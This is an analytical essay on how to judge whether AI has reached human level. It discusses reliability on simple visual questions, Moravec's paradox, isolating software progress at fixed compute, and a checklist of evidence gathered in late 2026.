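Models that can do three days of expert programming still make mistakes on very simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

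*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try, their average fell to 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%. All five could solve every group when given several tries, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently.

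Small error rates add up over long jobs. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time, unless somebody catches the errors.

These scores don't measure how often AI fails at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, which makes failures more common than in a random sample. People make careless mistakes too, so the human-level standard should be the measured score of people who answer the same questions repeatedly, not an assumed 100%. Meeting that standard would show only that a model is reliable on short questions.

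Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Using 2,876 questions about images, *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on similar tasks. The benchmark did not use model results to establish that people could answer its questions, so selecting questions that models had failed cannot explain these weaknesses.

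Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, but perhaps less than 100,000 years to improve abstract thought. Seeing feels effortless because the brain's system for it is so refined, which also makes it hard to copy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox mostly reflects which problems AI researchers have found worth working on.

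Moravec's paradox is weaker than it was, since the best models now answer most simple questions about images correctly. But seeing is only the first step in physical work. METR's time-horizon tasks, TasteVal and *Humanity's First Exam* all take place on a computer, so they offer only indirect evidence about physical skills. A model could get full marks on them without being able to clear a table. The errors models still make in vision fit Moravec's expectation that machines would master physical skills last. A forecaster can leave physical work out of the definition, as Cotra did by considering only remote workers, but should then say "human level at work done on a computer".

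### Giving software the credit

If a model released in 2028 matched people in every way, its developer would probably have used much more compute than any company did in 2026. To measure software's contribution, researchers would have to hold compute fixed.

The cleanest method is to fix the amount of training compute, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, and train a new model with that amount each year using the best software available. If the 2028 model passes a test that the 2026 model failed, better software caused the improvement. A cheaper method is to compare existing models trained with about the same amount of compute, as Epoch AI did with gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. Both methods require companies to disclose how much compute they used. If Anthropic published the figure for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, outsiders could look for an older model trained with about the same amount and compare the two on TasteVal.

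A test should also hold constant the compute a model uses while it works. TasteVal limits the chip time for experiments but not how much a model can think within the five days. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its efficiency rose 1.38-fold at 53% higher cost, although the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. Some apparent improvement in judgement may therefore come from more compute.

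The same correction would make the growth in time horizons much slower. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth since 2023 to software. If that share still holds, software alone would double the horizon about every 7.8 months instead of every 3.6. Going from a horizon of 27 hours to one working year, about 2,000 hours, takes 6.2 doublings. That would take just under two years at the current pace but about four years with software alone, and longer if fixed compute also slowed the search for better software.

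The software share may have changed because companies have rapidly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the cost of this increase would slow growth in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### A checklist

A claim that AI has reached human level should therefore rest on several kinds of evidence. The table compares a standard for each kind with the evidence available in late 2026.

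| Item | What would count as a pass | Evidence so far | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Employers accept AI's work in most occupations, including work that no program can check | Leading models fell short of an employee's standard at one research group | No |
| Reliability | AI makes no more mistakes than people on both easy questions and long tasks | The best models averaged 86% when they had to be right every time | Not shown, and weakest in vision |
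| Learning | AI masters unfamiliar work with as much instruction and practice as a new employee gets | Models train on thousands of times as many words as a person reads | No |
| Cost | Work of the same quality costs no more than a person's | About a thirtieth of the experts' cost on TasteVal | Yes, on some tasks |
| Research without people | AI chooses problems and produces useful results for months without human direction | AI can work for up to five days on problems that people set | No |

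The evidence on breadth comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index. One employer is a small sample, but the result shows that a top score on an index doesn't mean a model is ready for a job.

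Existing tests cover learning least well. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) lists several rival measures of machine intelligence, including François Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A practical version would give an AI system and several new employees the same unfamiliar job, the same manuals and the same month of feedback. The job would have to be absent from the system's training data, or the test might measure memory instead of learning.

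Models seem to learn more during a task than they used to. On TasteVal, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving their test scores after 30 of the 40 chip-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models often only adjusted the settings of their first solution. But this skill came from training on far more text than any person could read, so it does not meet the standard for learning from a human amount of experience.

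Current evidence clearly shows AI meeting only the cost criterion, and only for work it can already do. A cheap answer that an expert has to check and correct may cost more than having the expert do the task.

A recent pilot study could be extended to test whether research still needs people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Researchers could gradually reduce the human hours to zero and see whether progress continued. Anthropic's doubled pace of progress does not meet this standard, because people still directed the research.

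### Results that would count against it

A widening gap between checkable work and work that needs judgement would be strong evidence that AI is not approaching human level in general. At the current rate, time horizons would reach about 270 hours by November 2027. If METR's staff still found every AI-designed test useless then, a tenfold increase in the horizon would have brought no visible improvement in designing tests. Naam argues that a related gap is already growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend.

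TasteVal could provide similar evidence. If models kept getting more efficient while their final scores levelled off, they would only be reaching the same results sooner, which would undermine forecasts that AI will soon do better research than people. A plateau would be weaker evidence if models already scored close to the maximum, since the test may have become too easy to show further progress.

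The most important test of whether software progress alone can reach human level would be to train models with a fixed amount of compute. If models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP stopped improving on the checklist while models trained with more compute continued to improve, the remaining progress would be due to growing compute. AI might still reach human level, but not through better software alone.
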